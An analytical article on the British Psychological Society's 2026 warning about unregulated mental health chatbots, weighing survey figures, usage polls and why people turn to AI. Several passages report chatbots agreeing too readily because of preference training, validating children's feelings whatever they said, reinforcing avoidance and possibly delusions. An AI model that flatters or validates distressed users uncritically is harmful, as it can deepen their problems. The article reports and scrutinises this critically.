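# The British Psychological Society's 2026 warning about unregulated mental health chatbots

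## What the British Psychological Society said and whom it represents

The British Psychological Society (BPS) is the professional and learned body for psychologists in the United Kingdom. In autumn 2026 it surveyed 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists, most of whom were worried about clients turning to artificial intelligence (AI) for help with their mental health. Alongside the survey, the BPS warned about "unregulated" AI chatbots, which are programs that converse with users in writing or speech.

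*Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reported the warning for the Press Association, the UK's national news agency, on 30 October 2026. On the same day, *Semnal de alarmă privind sfaturile despre sănătatea mintală oferite de inteligența artificială* (Tarziu, 2026) summarised The Independent's story for the Romanian news agency Mediafax. These two reports date the warning to the end of October, though some accounts place it in November. This account relies on such press reports, not on a release from the society itself, so the exact wording is somewhat uncertain.

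Newton's opening sentence reports that psychologists are concerned about unregulated chatbots giving "unqualified and harmful" information to people who seek mental health advice. The phrase was central to the story, but Newton attributes it only to psychologists in general, so it could have come from an officer of the society or from a practitioner answering the survey. The claim that the information is harmful concerns its effects, and evidence about what happens to users could in principle confirm or refute it. "Unqualified" means that nobody with relevant training vouches for the information, which can still be good, as when an untrained friend tells somebody to see their GP.

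According to Newton, large majorities of the respondents were specifically concerned that no clinician oversees what chatbots tell clients, that the information may be wrong, and that clients are coming to rely too heavily on the technology. About three quarters said that it is already harming their clients' wellbeing. One member of the society said in the survey that people may be turning to AI because it feels "safer", and warned that this could leave them more isolated. Tarziu gives the same figure for over-reliance that Newton gives for the lack of clinical oversight. Newton's version is the better guide because it lists each worry with its own percentage, and Tarziu was summarising another outlet's article.

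It is less clear what the society wants done. Its concern about missing oversight implies that it wants more, but the chatbot's maker, the National Health Service (NHS) and a public regulator could each provide it, at very different cost. Calling the chatbots "unregulated" suggests that rules are part of the answer, but not which rules. The society did make one explicit request in its own words in May 2025, when it asked the government to spend more on mental health staff.

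### The society and the professions around it

Psychologists founded the society in 1901, and it has held a royal charter since 1965. Its members include researchers, lecturers, students and practitioners who see clients. It publishes journals, accredits university courses, maintains a code of ethics and comments on public policy related to psychology. It also awards chartered status, which is a mark of professional standing but not a licence to practise.

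The Health and Care Professions Council, not the society, is the statutory regulator of practitioner psychologists. It keeps the legal register and can remove people from it. Practitioner psychologists must be on that register to use the legally protected titles, but they need not belong to the BPS. Neither body has authority over a company that offers a chatbot to the public, so the warning of October 2026 had no legal force. Its weight depends on the expertise of the people behind it and the quality of their evidence.

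As well as psychologists, the survey covered counsellors and psychotherapists, whose professions have their own membership bodies, some of which have issued similar warnings. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) collected reports from therapists who work with under-18s. In BACP's *Therapists warn of dangers as children turn to AI*, they described tools that encouraged children to diagnose themselves with conditions such as ADHD and OCD, reinforced their avoidance of things they feared, and validated their feelings whatever they said. The National Counselling & Psychotherapy Society (NCPS) has drafted principles for the makers of such tools. Its *First blueprint to make AI mental health tools…* warns that chatbots and apps without clear boundaries risk serious harm, above all to children and young people.

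The agreement between these bodies is some evidence for the warning, because their members hear directly from people who have used chatbots and then sought human help. It is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because the professions overlap and their members see the same selection of the population. That selection leaves out people whom a chatbot helped enough that they never looked for a therapist. A body whose members provide therapy also has reasons to stress what a machine cannot do and to ask for more funding for therapists. These points do not show that the warning is wrong, but they are reasons to check it against studies of chatbots and their users.

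Human therapy can also be unregulated. O'Malley (2026), in *Britain's therapy industry has an accountability problem*, an opinion piece published five days after the warning, discussed a report in which psychotherapy's own professional bodies called for statutory regulation of their field, arguing that the public does not currently have "sufficient public protection". Someone who switches from a chatbot to a human therapist may therefore still be using an unregulated service.

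### The chatbots in question

Most chatbots in use today run on large language models, which are programs that calculate which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next in a text. Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text until its predictions are good. At that stage it can continue a diary entry as readily as a medical textbook, but it has no particular tendency to be helpful. The developers then train it further to answer people, often by having human raters compare sample answers and making answers like the preferred ones more probable.

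Suppose somebody types that they have stopped sleeping and see no point in getting up. The program takes that message and the earlier conversation as input and produces a reply fragment by fragment. Companies usually add safety measures, such as automatic detection of messages about suicide, which can trigger a reply with a helpline number. The program's reply may well be sensible and kind, but it may also be wrong in the same confident tone, because the program can produce fluent sentences whether or not it has accurate information about the person. The second stage of training also matters for mental health because people often prefer answers that agree with them, so a program trained on their preferences can learn to agree too readily.

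A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is one that its maker offers for any use and does not present as a health product. Someone can use the same program to draft a cover letter and later to discuss a bereavement, and nothing about the product marks the change. A purpose-built mental health chatbot is one that its maker designs and presents as a way to treat or support people with mental health problems. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, the charity's account of its own polling, gives Wysa and Woebot as examples. Most people in that poll who had used a chatbot for support had used a general-purpose one.

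The distinction concerns only what a product is for. A purpose-built chatbot need not use a large language model. Woebot, in its best-known form, used replies that its staff had written in advance, which limited both what it could discuss and what it could get wrong. Other purpose-built products give a general language model narrower instructions. A therapeutic purpose does not guarantee that anyone has tested the product properly, but it does mean that the maker has accepted that distressed people will use it and can plan for them. The maker's stated purpose also matters in law because it largely determines whether a product counts as a medical device.

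Chatbots are only part of the AI that a client may come across. In *Our call for clearer AI regulation in mental health*, BACP asks policymakers to distinguish between tools used in clinical care, tools for administration, and tools that the public uses outside formal healthcare. An app that an NHS service gives clients to use between appointments belongs to the first group, software that a therapist uses to write up notes belongs to the second, and ChatGPT, when a teenager talks to it at home, belongs to the third. BACP says that without this distinction, the people who buy and recommend these tools cannot be confident about which ones are safe or regulated. The BPS warning mainly concerns the third group, where no professional has chosen the tool and perhaps none knows that the client is using it.

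This is what practitioners mean by a lack of clinical oversight. Clinical oversight means that a qualified person assesses the client, watches for signs of risk and answers for the care. If a client mentions in passing that life no longer seems worth living, for example, a practitioner can ask whether they have thought about ending it, whether they have a plan and the means to carry it out, and who is at home with them. Depending on the answers, the practitioner may agree a safety plan, contact the client's GP or call in a crisis team, and will then need to follow up. If the practitioner handles this badly, the client or the family can hold them to account.

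A chatbot can ask many of the same questions, but without further arrangements, no qualified person sees the answers or has a duty to act on them. Several chatbot makers have clinicians advise on product design, which is different from oversight by a qualified person. Such advice can improve the typical reply, but the adviser does not know that a particular user stopped eating last week. In intermediate arrangements, a service offers a chatbot to clients it has already assessed, and a staff member reviews what the software flags. A practitioner who objects to a chatbot used alone might accept the same software under those conditions.

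### The statement of May 2025

The society had taken a public position on chatbots nearly eighteen months before the warning. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, had talked about using AI to reduce loneliness and treat mental health problems. The BPS (2025) responded on 9 May with a statement from Roman Raczka, then its president, under a headline saying that AI was no "silver bullet" for mental health services.

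Raczka said that AI should not replace human support and that chatbots should "complement existing services". He argued that AI cannot reproduce genuine human empathy, so users risk an illusion of connection. He also raised concerns about data privacy and becoming too dependent on the technology. But he said that AI, used appropriately, can offer an anonymous, non-judgemental space at any hour, which "could be a useful addition" to in-person services.

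Raczka also said that NHS waiting lists for mental health support were at an all-time high, which could tempt people to see AI as a direct replacement for care. He called for more government investment in the mental health workforce so that people who are struggling can get timely support in person. The statement included no call for new rules on chatbots and no demands on the companies that make them.

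In 2025 the society was responding to a technology executive's ideas about what AI might do, and a single officer set out principles for its use. By October 2026 it had practitioners describing what they believed was happening to their own clients. Raczka's 2025 objection would apply even to a chatbot that never made a mistake, because it would still lack empathy and could still crowd out human contact. Wrong information and missing clinical oversight are prominent in Newton's report but absent from the 2025 statement. These objections concern how the products work and how people come to use them, so better products or better arrangements could in principle meet them.

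Other parts of the position did not change. Concerns about dependence and isolation appear in both years. Raczka's "illusion of connection" and the member's 2026 remark about growing isolation express much the same fear, that talking to a machine will leave people more alone. Both also described the appeal of chatbots, but they assessed it differently. Raczka called a space without judgement potentially useful. The member meant something similar in saying that AI feels "safer", but saw that feeling as a reason people might withdraw from others. Which of them is right depends on whether users go on to talk to someone or stop trying to.

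The reported warning is about unregulated chatbots, not all chatbots in mental health care. It is compatible with Raczka's view that a chatbot may be a useful addition to a service run by people. The two would conflict only if the society thought that no regulation or oversight could make chatbots safe enough, which is a much stronger claim than the press reported.

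## The survey of 197 practitioners and what its figures can show

The published results of the BPS survey are six percentages. Newton reports that seven in ten of the 197 practitioners were somewhat or very concerned about clients using AI for mental health support. More were worried about specific problems: 88% about the lack of clinical oversight, 87% about inaccurate information and 80% about clients relying too heavily on the technology. In addition, 76% said that it is negatively affecting clients' wellbeing. The sixth figure, which made the headline, is a 49% rise that practitioners saw over "the last 12 months" in the number of "patients" who turn to AI for support, according to Newton.

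Press coverage of the survey omits the questionnaire, the survey dates, the recruitment method and the response rate. Without the questionnaire, readers cannot tell whether practitioners described their worries in their own words or ticked them on a list, which usually produces higher numbers. Readers also need the dates to know when "the last 12 months" began. The coverage does not break down the 197 by profession or workplace, although a psychologist on an NHS ward and a counsellor in private practice see quite different people. The most serious gaps are the recruitment method and response rate, because readers need them to judge whether the 197 represent other practitioners.

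### Who answered

For a share p in a random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error due to chance is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If the society had drawn its 197 practitioners at random, the margin for the 70% who were concerned would be about 6 percentage points either way, so the true share would probably lie between 64% and 76%. For the 88% the margin would be about 4.5 points. The difference between 88% and 87% is about two people, so the survey cannot show which of those two worries is more common. The sample is large enough to show that a majority is concerned, provided the selection was random.

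Nothing in the coverage indicates that the sample was random. Professional bodies often send an open invitation and count whoever replies, and people reply more readily when a subject bothers them. Suppose a body invites 1,000 practitioners, half of whom are concerned about AI. If 28% of the concerned half and 12% of the other half reply, the body receives 140 answers from concerned practitioners and 60 from the rest. It will then report that 70% are concerned, which is 20 points too high, about three times the margin for chance error. A larger survey with the same response rates would have the same bias. With 10,000 invitations, the body would receive 2,000 answers and the margin would fall to 2 points, but it would still report 70%.

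These response rates are invented. The real bias could be smaller, or it could run the other way if AI enthusiasts are the most likely to reply. Nobody can estimate it without knowing how the society found its respondents and how many people ignored the invitation.

The wording of an invitation can also affect who responds. It's Complicated, a Berlin-based platform for finding therapists, recruited openly for its 2026 survey of clients and practitioners. The platform told people on the invitation page that self-help chatbots had links to "real harm in Europe, including documented deaths". Readers who were alarmed by this had more reason to take the survey than those who found it overblown. It is not known whether the BPS introduced its own survey in a similar way.

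The American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for psychologists in the United States, used a stronger design. It emailed a random sample of licensed psychologists between 9 and 26 April and received 1,242 completed questionnaires, according to its June 2026 press release, *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. The names came from state licensing boards and the APA's membership database, according to epocrates' digest for clinicians, *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026). Everyone who answered held a doctorate and treated patients directly.

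Even so, only 6.3% of those invited completed the survey. The association says it invited more than 22,000 psychologists, which would make the rate about 5.6%, while epocrates says more than 19,700, which fits the 6.3%. Undelivered emails might explain the difference. Random invitations prevent an organiser from filling a survey with its own contacts, but uninterested people can still ignore them.

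The American results nevertheless support the BPS's general finding. In the American Psychological Association's survey, 93% of psychologists had concerns about certain patients using chatbots, and 94% said that today's chatbots cannot treat conditions with appropriate nuance. Because a random sample in another country also produced large majorities, the BPS is less likely to have just happened to reach an anxious group. The exact level of concern remains uncertain in both countries.

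BACP's Mindometer, a survey of therapists, is the largest of the British comparisons, with 2,980 respondents in September 2025. That size keeps the margin for chance error below 2 percentage points, but it does not show that the respondents are typical of therapists. The Mindometer is more useful for its questions, some of which cover what therapists have noticed among their clients, not only what they fear.

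Clients seem to share some of the practitioners' worries. It's Complicated (2025) surveyed 225 clients and 80 therapists in private practice between July and September 2025. It found that 82.4% of the clients worried about inaccurate or harmful AI advice, and 70.9% of the therapists doubted the technology's accuracy. The respondents came through a therapy platform, so they probably value human therapy more than most people do. But clients don't risk losing work to a chatbot, so professional self-interest cannot be the only reason people doubt what chatbots tell them.

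### The 49% rise

Read plainly, Newton's sentence about the 49% means that the number of clients using AI grew by about half. A practitioner who knew of six such clients a year ago would now know of about nine. But 49% could also be the share of practitioners who noticed an increase of any size, or about 97 of the 197. The other hundred would have noticed no increase or been unsure. In that case, the survey would not show how fast use is growing.

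The wording of both the headline and the text supports the first reading, but there are reasons to doubt it. To calculate the growth in clients, the society would have needed each practitioner to count or estimate their AI-using clients at two points a year apart, and few are likely to keep such a record. It is much easier to ask whether the number has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Professional bodies often report answers in that form. In its figures on the mental health of over-65s, for example, BACP reports that 27% of therapists "have seen an increase". The BPS's five other percentages are also shares of practitioners.

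Organisations sometimes describe the same result differently from one publication to the next. In November 2025 BACP reported that 38% of therapists working with under-18s "have clients" who seek mental health guidance from AI. In February 2026 it reported, from the same survey, that 38% had "observed a rise" in children doing so. A therapist with two such clients in both years would fit the first description but not the second, so at least one of them is probably imprecise.

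The Society of Digital Psychiatry, a professional group concerned with technology in mental health care, made a similar error in reporting its own survey. It asked respondents whether they had treated cases in which AI had influenced a patient's beliefs or symptoms. It then described the third who said yes as having encountered someone using AI for mental health purposes, which is a much broader category. The British Psychological Society may have made a comparable mistake by turning "half of practitioners saw a rise" into "practitioners saw a rise of half". This is conjecture, but the British Psychological Society could settle it by publishing the question it asked.

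If the first reading is right, the result still depends on how the society combined the answers. If one practitioner's AI-using clients went from one to two, and another had ten in both years, their growth rates of 100% and 0% average 50%, but their combined number of AI-using clients rose only 9%, from 11 to 12. Averaging the rates gives the same weight to a practitioner with one such client as to a practitioner with ten, and small numbers can easily double. The starting level is also missing, so a 49% rise could mean that a typical practitioner went from two such clients to three or from ten to fifteen.

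Practitioners mostly know about a client's chatbot use only if the client mentions it, so the growth they see combines growth in use with growth in disclosure. Suppose a practitioner had 20 clients who used AI last year and has 20 this year, but 6 mentioned it last year and 9 did this year. The practitioner sees a 50% rise even though use hasn't changed. When use and disclosure both grow, the effects multiply. If use rose by a quarter and the share of users who disclose it rose by a fifth, the visible number would rise by half (1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5).

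Disclosure may well have risen, because news coverage makes the subject easier to bring up and practitioners have started to ask about it. Drawing on the APA's work, epocrates first advises clinicians to ask patients whether they use chatbots for mental health support. A practitioner who follows that advice will discover more users within weeks, even if chatbot use has not grown. Disclosure could also have fallen. If critical news stories make clients embarrassed about using a chatbot, fewer will mention it, and practitioners will underestimate the growth in use.

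There is little direct evidence about how many clients tell their therapist that they use AI. The best-known recent figure comes from *The Third in the Room*, It's Complicated's November 2026 report on its second survey. *Clients are supplementing therapy with AI* (Balick, 2026) describes the survey as covering 324 clients and therapy seekers and 300 therapists across Europe. Balick, who contributed a comment to the report, gives two incompatible versions of the figure. According to the headline, six in ten clients have not told their therapist that they use AI, but according to the text, "only six in ten" have.

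Balick cites the figure as evidence that most of this use goes unnoticed, which would not follow if most clients had disclosed it, so the argument supports the headline. But the sentence in the text could still be accurate and the headline a misreading of it. The article therefore leaves it unclear whether the disclosure rate is about 40% or about 60%.

Greater openness among clients about using AI probably does not account for all of the BPS's 49% figure, assuming that figure is a rise in clients at all. If 60% of clients who use AI now tell their therapist, disclosure alone could produce a 49% rise only if about 40% told them a year earlier. If 40% tell them now, the earlier rate would have to be about 27%. Either would be a large change for a single year, though a smaller change could account for a good part of the rise.

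On either version of the figure, practitioners do not know about a large group of users. Sentio, an American organisation that researches AI in therapy, calls this use "largely invisible inside the therapy room" in its summary of an APA article. The article features Sentio's own research, so it is not a wholly independent source. Practitioners' impressions of how AI affects their clients therefore come from the clients who chose to mention it. Those clients might have had a bad experience they wanted to discuss, or might be the most comfortable with the technology.

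*The Third in the Room* also provides the nearest check on the growth. Balick reports that 72% of the therapists had at least one client who talked in a session about using AI for mental health, up from 65% the year before. The direction agrees with the BPS survey, but the evidence is weak. The earlier survey had only 80 therapists, so even with random samples the margin of error on the seven-point difference would be about 12 points. It's Complicated also deliberately recruited beyond its own community the second time, so the two groups of therapists may differ for reasons unrelated to AI. A therapist counts towards the 72% after a single conversation, so the figure would not change if that therapist later had five more clients who use AI.

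### How 88% can worry when 70% are concerned

The BPS's figures appear to contradict each other. If all 197 practitioners answered every question, about 138 were somewhat or very concerned about clients using AI, but about 173 worried about the lack of clinical oversight. At least 35 people would then have worried about oversight without being even somewhat concerned about clients using AI.

A practitioner can think that most clients come to no harm from chatting to a program and still agree, when asked, that nobody qualified is overseeing it. The American Psychological Association found the same mixture of views among its psychologists. Of these, 54% were comfortable with some patients using chatbots and 93% had concerns about certain patients doing so, which means many must have said both.

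The answer options may also have differed. Newton's seven in ten combines "somewhat" and "very" concerned. The 88% may include people who were only slightly worried about oversight, whom Newton's figure would exclude.

A third possibility is that the society asked about particular worries only after a practitioner had said they were concerned. Survey organisers often limit follow-up questions in this way. This would change the figures much more, because the 88% would be a share of about 138 people, not 197, and would equal about 62% of the whole sample. The coverage neither confirms nor rules this out. The table gives the results on both assumptions.

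| What practitioners said | Published share | Practitioners, if all 197 answered | Share of all 197, if only the concerned answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about lack of clinical oversight | 88% | about 173 | about 62% |
| Worried about inaccurate information | 87% | about 171 | about 61% |
| Worried about over-reliance | 80% | about 158 | about 56% |
| AI is negatively affecting client wellbeing | 76% | about 150 | about 53% |

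The last column is a lower estimate because it counts everyone who skipped the follow-up as having no worry. Each share in it is still above half, though with a sample of this size the 53% could be above half by chance. On either assumption, most of the practitioners who answered had the first three worries, but Newton's description of the 88% as "almost nine in ten" may overstate how many did.

A press release can obscure who answered a survey question. The American Psychological Association (APA) asked some questions only about patients who had ongoing conversations with chatbots. In its release, it reports that 68% of psychologists with such patients had noticed them feeling supported or validated. In the next sentence, the APA writes only that "36% of psychologists" had patients who were becoming dependent on a chatbot. epocrates treats both figures as results for the narrower group,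 but a journalist who quoted the second sentence alone would have applied the 36% to all psychologists.

In February 2026 BACP wrote that 64% of therapists thought the public's mental health had worsened in the previous twelve months, "with 43% linking AI technologies as a contributing factor". It is similarly unclear whether this means 43% of all the therapists or 43% of those who saw a decline, which would be about 28% of the total.

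### Harm that practitioners fear and harm that they have seen

Newton reports that 76% of practitioners say AI is negatively affecting client wellbeing. This would be the most important of the six findings if it recorded what they had observed. Newton words it as a statement about the present, unlike the three worries before it. But it ends the same list, and the society may have offered "negative impact on client wellbeing" as a fourth concern to tick. In that case, the 76% would measure how many practitioners fear harm, as the figures for the other three worries do.

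Even as an observation, the figure describes practitioners, not clients. If every practitioner had eight clients who use AI, and it left one of the eight worse off in three quarters of practices and nobody worse off in the rest, about 76% of practitioners could truthfully say that AI is harming client wellbeing. Yet it would be harming fewer than one in ten of the clients who use it. Practitioners could give the same answer if it harmed most of them. The wording also sets no minimum for the harm, which could be a few nights of lost sleep or a suicidal crisis.

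Practitioners in other surveys report specific problems much less often. BACP's Mindometer survey found that 28% of therapists had noticed clients receiving unhelpful advice from tools such as ChatGPT. Among therapists who work with children and young people, 19% reported that a child had received harmful advice. Both figures are far below 76%, although they probably miss some cases because therapists can only report what they hear about. They also predate the BPS survey by a year, during which chatbot use continued to grow.

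In the American Psychological Association's survey, 97% of psychologists said that chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs. Of those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 15% said that their patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. The two figures are compatible because the first covers what psychologists think is possible, not just what they have observed, and includes negative behaviours, which are much more common than delusions. Still, 15% is a serious finding for an outcome as grave as delusion.

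The BPS's 76% is closer to the American figures for what chatbots might do than to those for what psychologists had noticed. This makes it more likely that the figure reflects a general judgement about AI, though the comparison is rough because "negatively affecting wellbeing" covers far more than delusions or dependence. Practitioners can also misjudge cause. A client who talks to a chatbot late into the night and is getting worse may be getting worse because of the chatbot, or may be turning to it because they are getting worse. A practitioner who sees the client for an hour a week will often find it hard to tell which. Studies that compare users with similar non-users are better suited to the question.

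Newton's figures don't cover benefits, but the American Psychological Association did ask about them. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 41% said patients used the chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills, and 36% reported growing dependency. Many psychologists presumably reported both, perhaps about the same patient.

Professionals also give more divided answers when a survey lets them weigh risks against benefits. In the American Psychiatric Association's *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026), a survey of its members, 40% said that AI-assisted treatment is riskier than traditional approaches, 38% said that AI would make professionals more effective, and 23% were uncertain about the balance. That survey concerned AI in treatment, not clients using chatbots on their own, so psychiatrists had more reason to be hopeful. But it is quite possible that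 many of the 150 or so practitioners who told the BPS that AI is affecting clients badly would also have said, if asked, that it had helped some clients.

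## How many people use chatbots for mental health, and why

About a third of UK adults appear to have used AI for emotional support or something close to it, and far fewer do so every week. These estimates have to come from surveys of the public, because practitioners see only the people who come to them for help. The figures vary widely, mostly because the surveys cover different groups and use different questions.

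### Surveys of adults

Mental Health UK reports that 37% of adults have used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Censuswide polled a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people aged 16 and over in late October and early November 2025. The 37% combines those who answered "Yes, regularly" and "Yes, occasionally", and the charity mentions no time limit. "Wellbeing" covers much more than treating a mental health problem, so someone who occasionally asks ChatGPT how to sleep better before an exam could reasonably have said yes.

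For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the AI Security Institute, a government research body, surveyed 2,028 people in a sample designed to match the census. It found that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The weekly and daily figures are more relevant to over-reliance, since few people become dependent on something they rarely use. But the survey also counted companionship and social interaction, so the figures include people who chat to a fictional character for fun as well as people who describe a panic attack. eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025) described the whole 33% as therapy users.

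The Oxford Internet Institute surveyed 2,000 UK adults for *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) and found that 31% of regular users of large language models use them for personal and emotional support, such as talking through problems. This figure excludes adults who don't use the models regularly. If half of adults were regular users, it would equal about 16% of all adults.

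The charity Mind reports in *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026) that, among people who had used a chatbot for their mental health in the previous 12 months, 60% used one instead of formal support such as a GP, counselling or NHS talking therapies. If a third of adults had used a chatbot for their mental health in that period, about 20% of adults would have used one instead of formal support. Some of those people might never have sought professional help anyway.

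Surveys have also asked whether people would be willing to use AI for their mental health. Health Tech World's *Four in 10 UK adults open to AI counselling* (2026) describes a Bournemouth University study in which 41% of UK participants said they would be happy to use AI for counselling. Gifford (2026), in *Why are we turning to AI for mental health support?*, cites a YouGov poll in which 59% of UK adults said they would never talk to a chatbot about their mental health. In Mental Health UK's poll, only 37% ruled out using AI for their mental health in future. "Talk about" probably suggests a more intimate conversation than "support", which would put more people off. People may also use chatbots despite feeling uncomfortable with them. In BACP's 2025 *Public Perceptions Survey*, only 18% of adults said they would be comfortable discussing their mental health with a chatbot.

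### Students and teenagers

The University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) summarises a peer-reviewed study of 2,020 of the university's students. One in four had used generative AI for mental health support in the previous six months. Only 9.1% of the students invited took part, and the researchers warn that one university may not represent the country.

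The Cibyl Student Mental Health Study 2026 surveyed 4,637 students and recent graduates, and its results depended heavily on the question. Wonkhe's *Students are turning to chatbots for mental health support* (2026) reports that 33% said they use an AI tool to help manage their mental health, but only 18% named a chatbot among the places they had turned to when struggling. The second figure is closer to what worries the BPS, because the first can include uses such as keeping a mood diary or planning a difficult week.

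Estimates differ most for teenagers. The Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence, surveyed nearly 11,000 children aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales. Its *Mental health and experiences of violence* (2025) reports that a quarter had turned to AI chatbots for help, and its *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support* gives the period as the past year. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* surveyed 24,132 secondary school and college students in England. Nearly 3% had used AI for such support, according to Sandle (2026) in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*.

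Age explains part of the gap. More than half of the students in the larger study were aged 11 to 14, and younger children use chatbots less. But even if none of the 11-to-14-year-olds had used AI for support, the rate among the older students would be only about 7%. The wording of the survey questions probably matters more. A teenager who asks a chatbot how to stop worrying about a friend may call that "help" without thinking of it as mental health support. The larger study also concerned general-purpose AI, which would leave out companion apps and purpose-built mental health chatbots.

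Estimates from elsewhere also vary widely. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites American samples in which 24% and 35% of adults had used large language models for mental health, and a review in which estimates for AI users ranged from 3% to 70%. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* attributes this variation to sampling methods and differing definitions of support.

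| Survey | Who the percentage describes | Period | Use counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental Health UK | UK adults (16+) | None stated | Supporting mental health or wellbeing | 37% |
| AI Security Institute | UK participants | Past year | Emotional purposes, including companionship | 33% |
| Oxford Internet Institute | Regular users of language models | None stated | Personal and emotional support | 31% |
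| Mind | People who used chatbots for mental health | Past year | Use in place of formal support | 60% |
| University of Bath | Students at one university | Past six months | Mental health support | 25% |
| Youth Endowment Fund | Ages 13 to 17, England and Wales | Past year | Mental health support | 25% |

### Whether use is growing

Showing growth requires a survey that repeats its question, because a difference between two of these surveys could come from the wording or the sample. The closest example is American and was led from RAND, a policy research organisation. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13.1% of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21, surveyed in February and March 2025, had sought advice or help from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among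 US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a share of 19.2% among another 1,009 surveyed in November 2025.

That is a relative rise of 47%, close to the BPS's 49%, though the match is partly luck. With samples of this size, chance error alone means the true rise could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%, and weighting the answers widens that range. The second questionnaire also asked explicitly about mental health and added "stressed" to the list of feelings, which could have prompted more people to say yes. The later paper dates the first survey to 2024, but the first paper's dates put the surveys only eight or nine months apart.

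The share of all young people who sought such advice at least monthly hardly changed, from 8.6% in the first survey to 8.2% in the second. Among those who had ever sought it, the share fell from 65.5% to 42.8%, because almost all of the growth came from people who did so less than monthly. If something similar happened among British clients, practitioners could accurately report many more users even if no more clients relied on the technology.

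The growth was also concentrated among the youngest. The published figures imply that use among 12-to-17-year-olds roughly doubled, from about 8% to 16%. Use among 18-to-21-year-olds went from 22.2% to 24.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance because the first survey had only 147 people of that age.

Evidence of growth in Britain is more indirect. Gifford reports that the number of ChatGPT users in the UK rose from 6.5 million in September 2024 to 16 million a year later, about two and a half times as many. Even if the share who discuss their mental health had fallen by two fifths over that year, their number would still have grown by nearly half. A rise as large as the one the BPS reports is therefore plausible, although the BPS figure covers a later twelve-month period. Cibyl and BACP both run annual surveys and could measure the trend directly by repeating their 2026 questions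 about AI.

### Signs of suicidal planning in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, can analyse users' conversations directly. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), it estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied that share to roughly 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people a week worldwide. OpenAI also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people. The two groups may overlap.

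If the UK's 16 million users all used ChatGPT every week and resembled users elsewhere, the 0.15% rate would mean 24,000 people. This is a rough estimate of how many people in the UK might have conversations that call for the kind of risk assessment a practitioner would carry out.

OpenAI warns that its detection system produces false positives, which matter a great deal when the system is looking for something rare. If 1,000 out of a million users were discussing suicidal plans, a system that caught 800 of them and wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else would flag about 1,500 people, or 0.15% of users. Nearly half of those would be false alarms, and the system would still miss 200 people in danger. These error rates are hypothetical, but they show why the real number could be well below 1.2 million or above it.

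The estimate covers one week, so the number of different people over a year could be much larger. It also does not measure whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition better or worse. OpenAI cautions that its future measurements may not be directly comparable, because its methods and users will change. For the same reason, multiplying the 0.15% by a more recent user count would give a doubtful result.

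### Why people choose a chatbot

In Mental Health UK's poll, the most common reason for using chatbots was ease of access, which 41% of people who had used them cited, while 24% cited long waits for mental health support and 24% cited discomfort about talking to friends or family about their mental health.

Many people who need treatment face long waits. The Youth Endowment Fund found that 53% of teenagers with a diagnosed condition were receiving no support. Roughly 27% of diagnosed teenagers were on a waiting list, a further 19% or so were neither receiving support nor waiting for it, and services had declined the referrals of about 7%. Shorter waits would help those on a list but would do little for teenagers who had never joined one. The survey does not show how many of those waiting had turned to chatbots.

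Mind's poll suggests that people may bypass formal support more often because they prefer AI than because they cannot get help. According to its news release, among the 60% who used a chatbot instead of formal support, 31% preferred AI, 18% could not get formal support and 11% said that the existing options did not meet their needs. Because these three figures add up to 60, they may be shares of everyone in the poll who had used a chatbot for mental health. If so, about half of the people who bypassed formal support did so because they preferred AI, and fewer than a third because they could not get help. If the release is worded correctly, preference is still the most common of the three reasons, but 40% of the group gave some other reason or none.

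The role of cost is harder to assess. McBain and colleagues suggest that low cost, immediacy and perceived privacy are likely reasons young Americans use chatbots, but their first survey did not ask for reasons. In the UK, where NHS therapy is free, a free chatbot saves money mainly for people who would otherwise pay for private therapy. Lisa Morrison, BACP's director of professional standards, policy and research, acknowledges in BACP's account of its 2026 public survey that AI is available around the clock and can feel anonymous. Someone in distress at two in the morning can get a reply within seconds, while their next appointment, NHS or private, may be days away.

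A BPS member mentioned in the society's survey the feeling that a machine is "safer". This feeling seems to come largely from not having to face another person's reaction. According to Wonkhe, students told Cibyl they used AI when they found it hard to talk or did not want to burden anyone, and many sounded embarrassed to admit it. In the second RAND survey, 63.3% of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. *Why do 42% of people trust AI* reports that a quarter of respondents to a survey by the insurer AXA feared stigma or negative judgement if they saw a professional.

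Chatbot conversations that users keep from friends and family still pass through a company's computers. In Mental Health UK's poll, 29% were worried about data privacy, and *Why Some Seek AI, Others Seek Therapists* (2025) found that concerns about privacy and reliability held back use among both students and other adults. The study also found that emotional benefit and personalisation were decisive in whether people adopted AI, while practical advantages alone did not predict adoption. Its students tended to treat AI as a complement to other help, whereas its wider adult sample approached it as a substitute.

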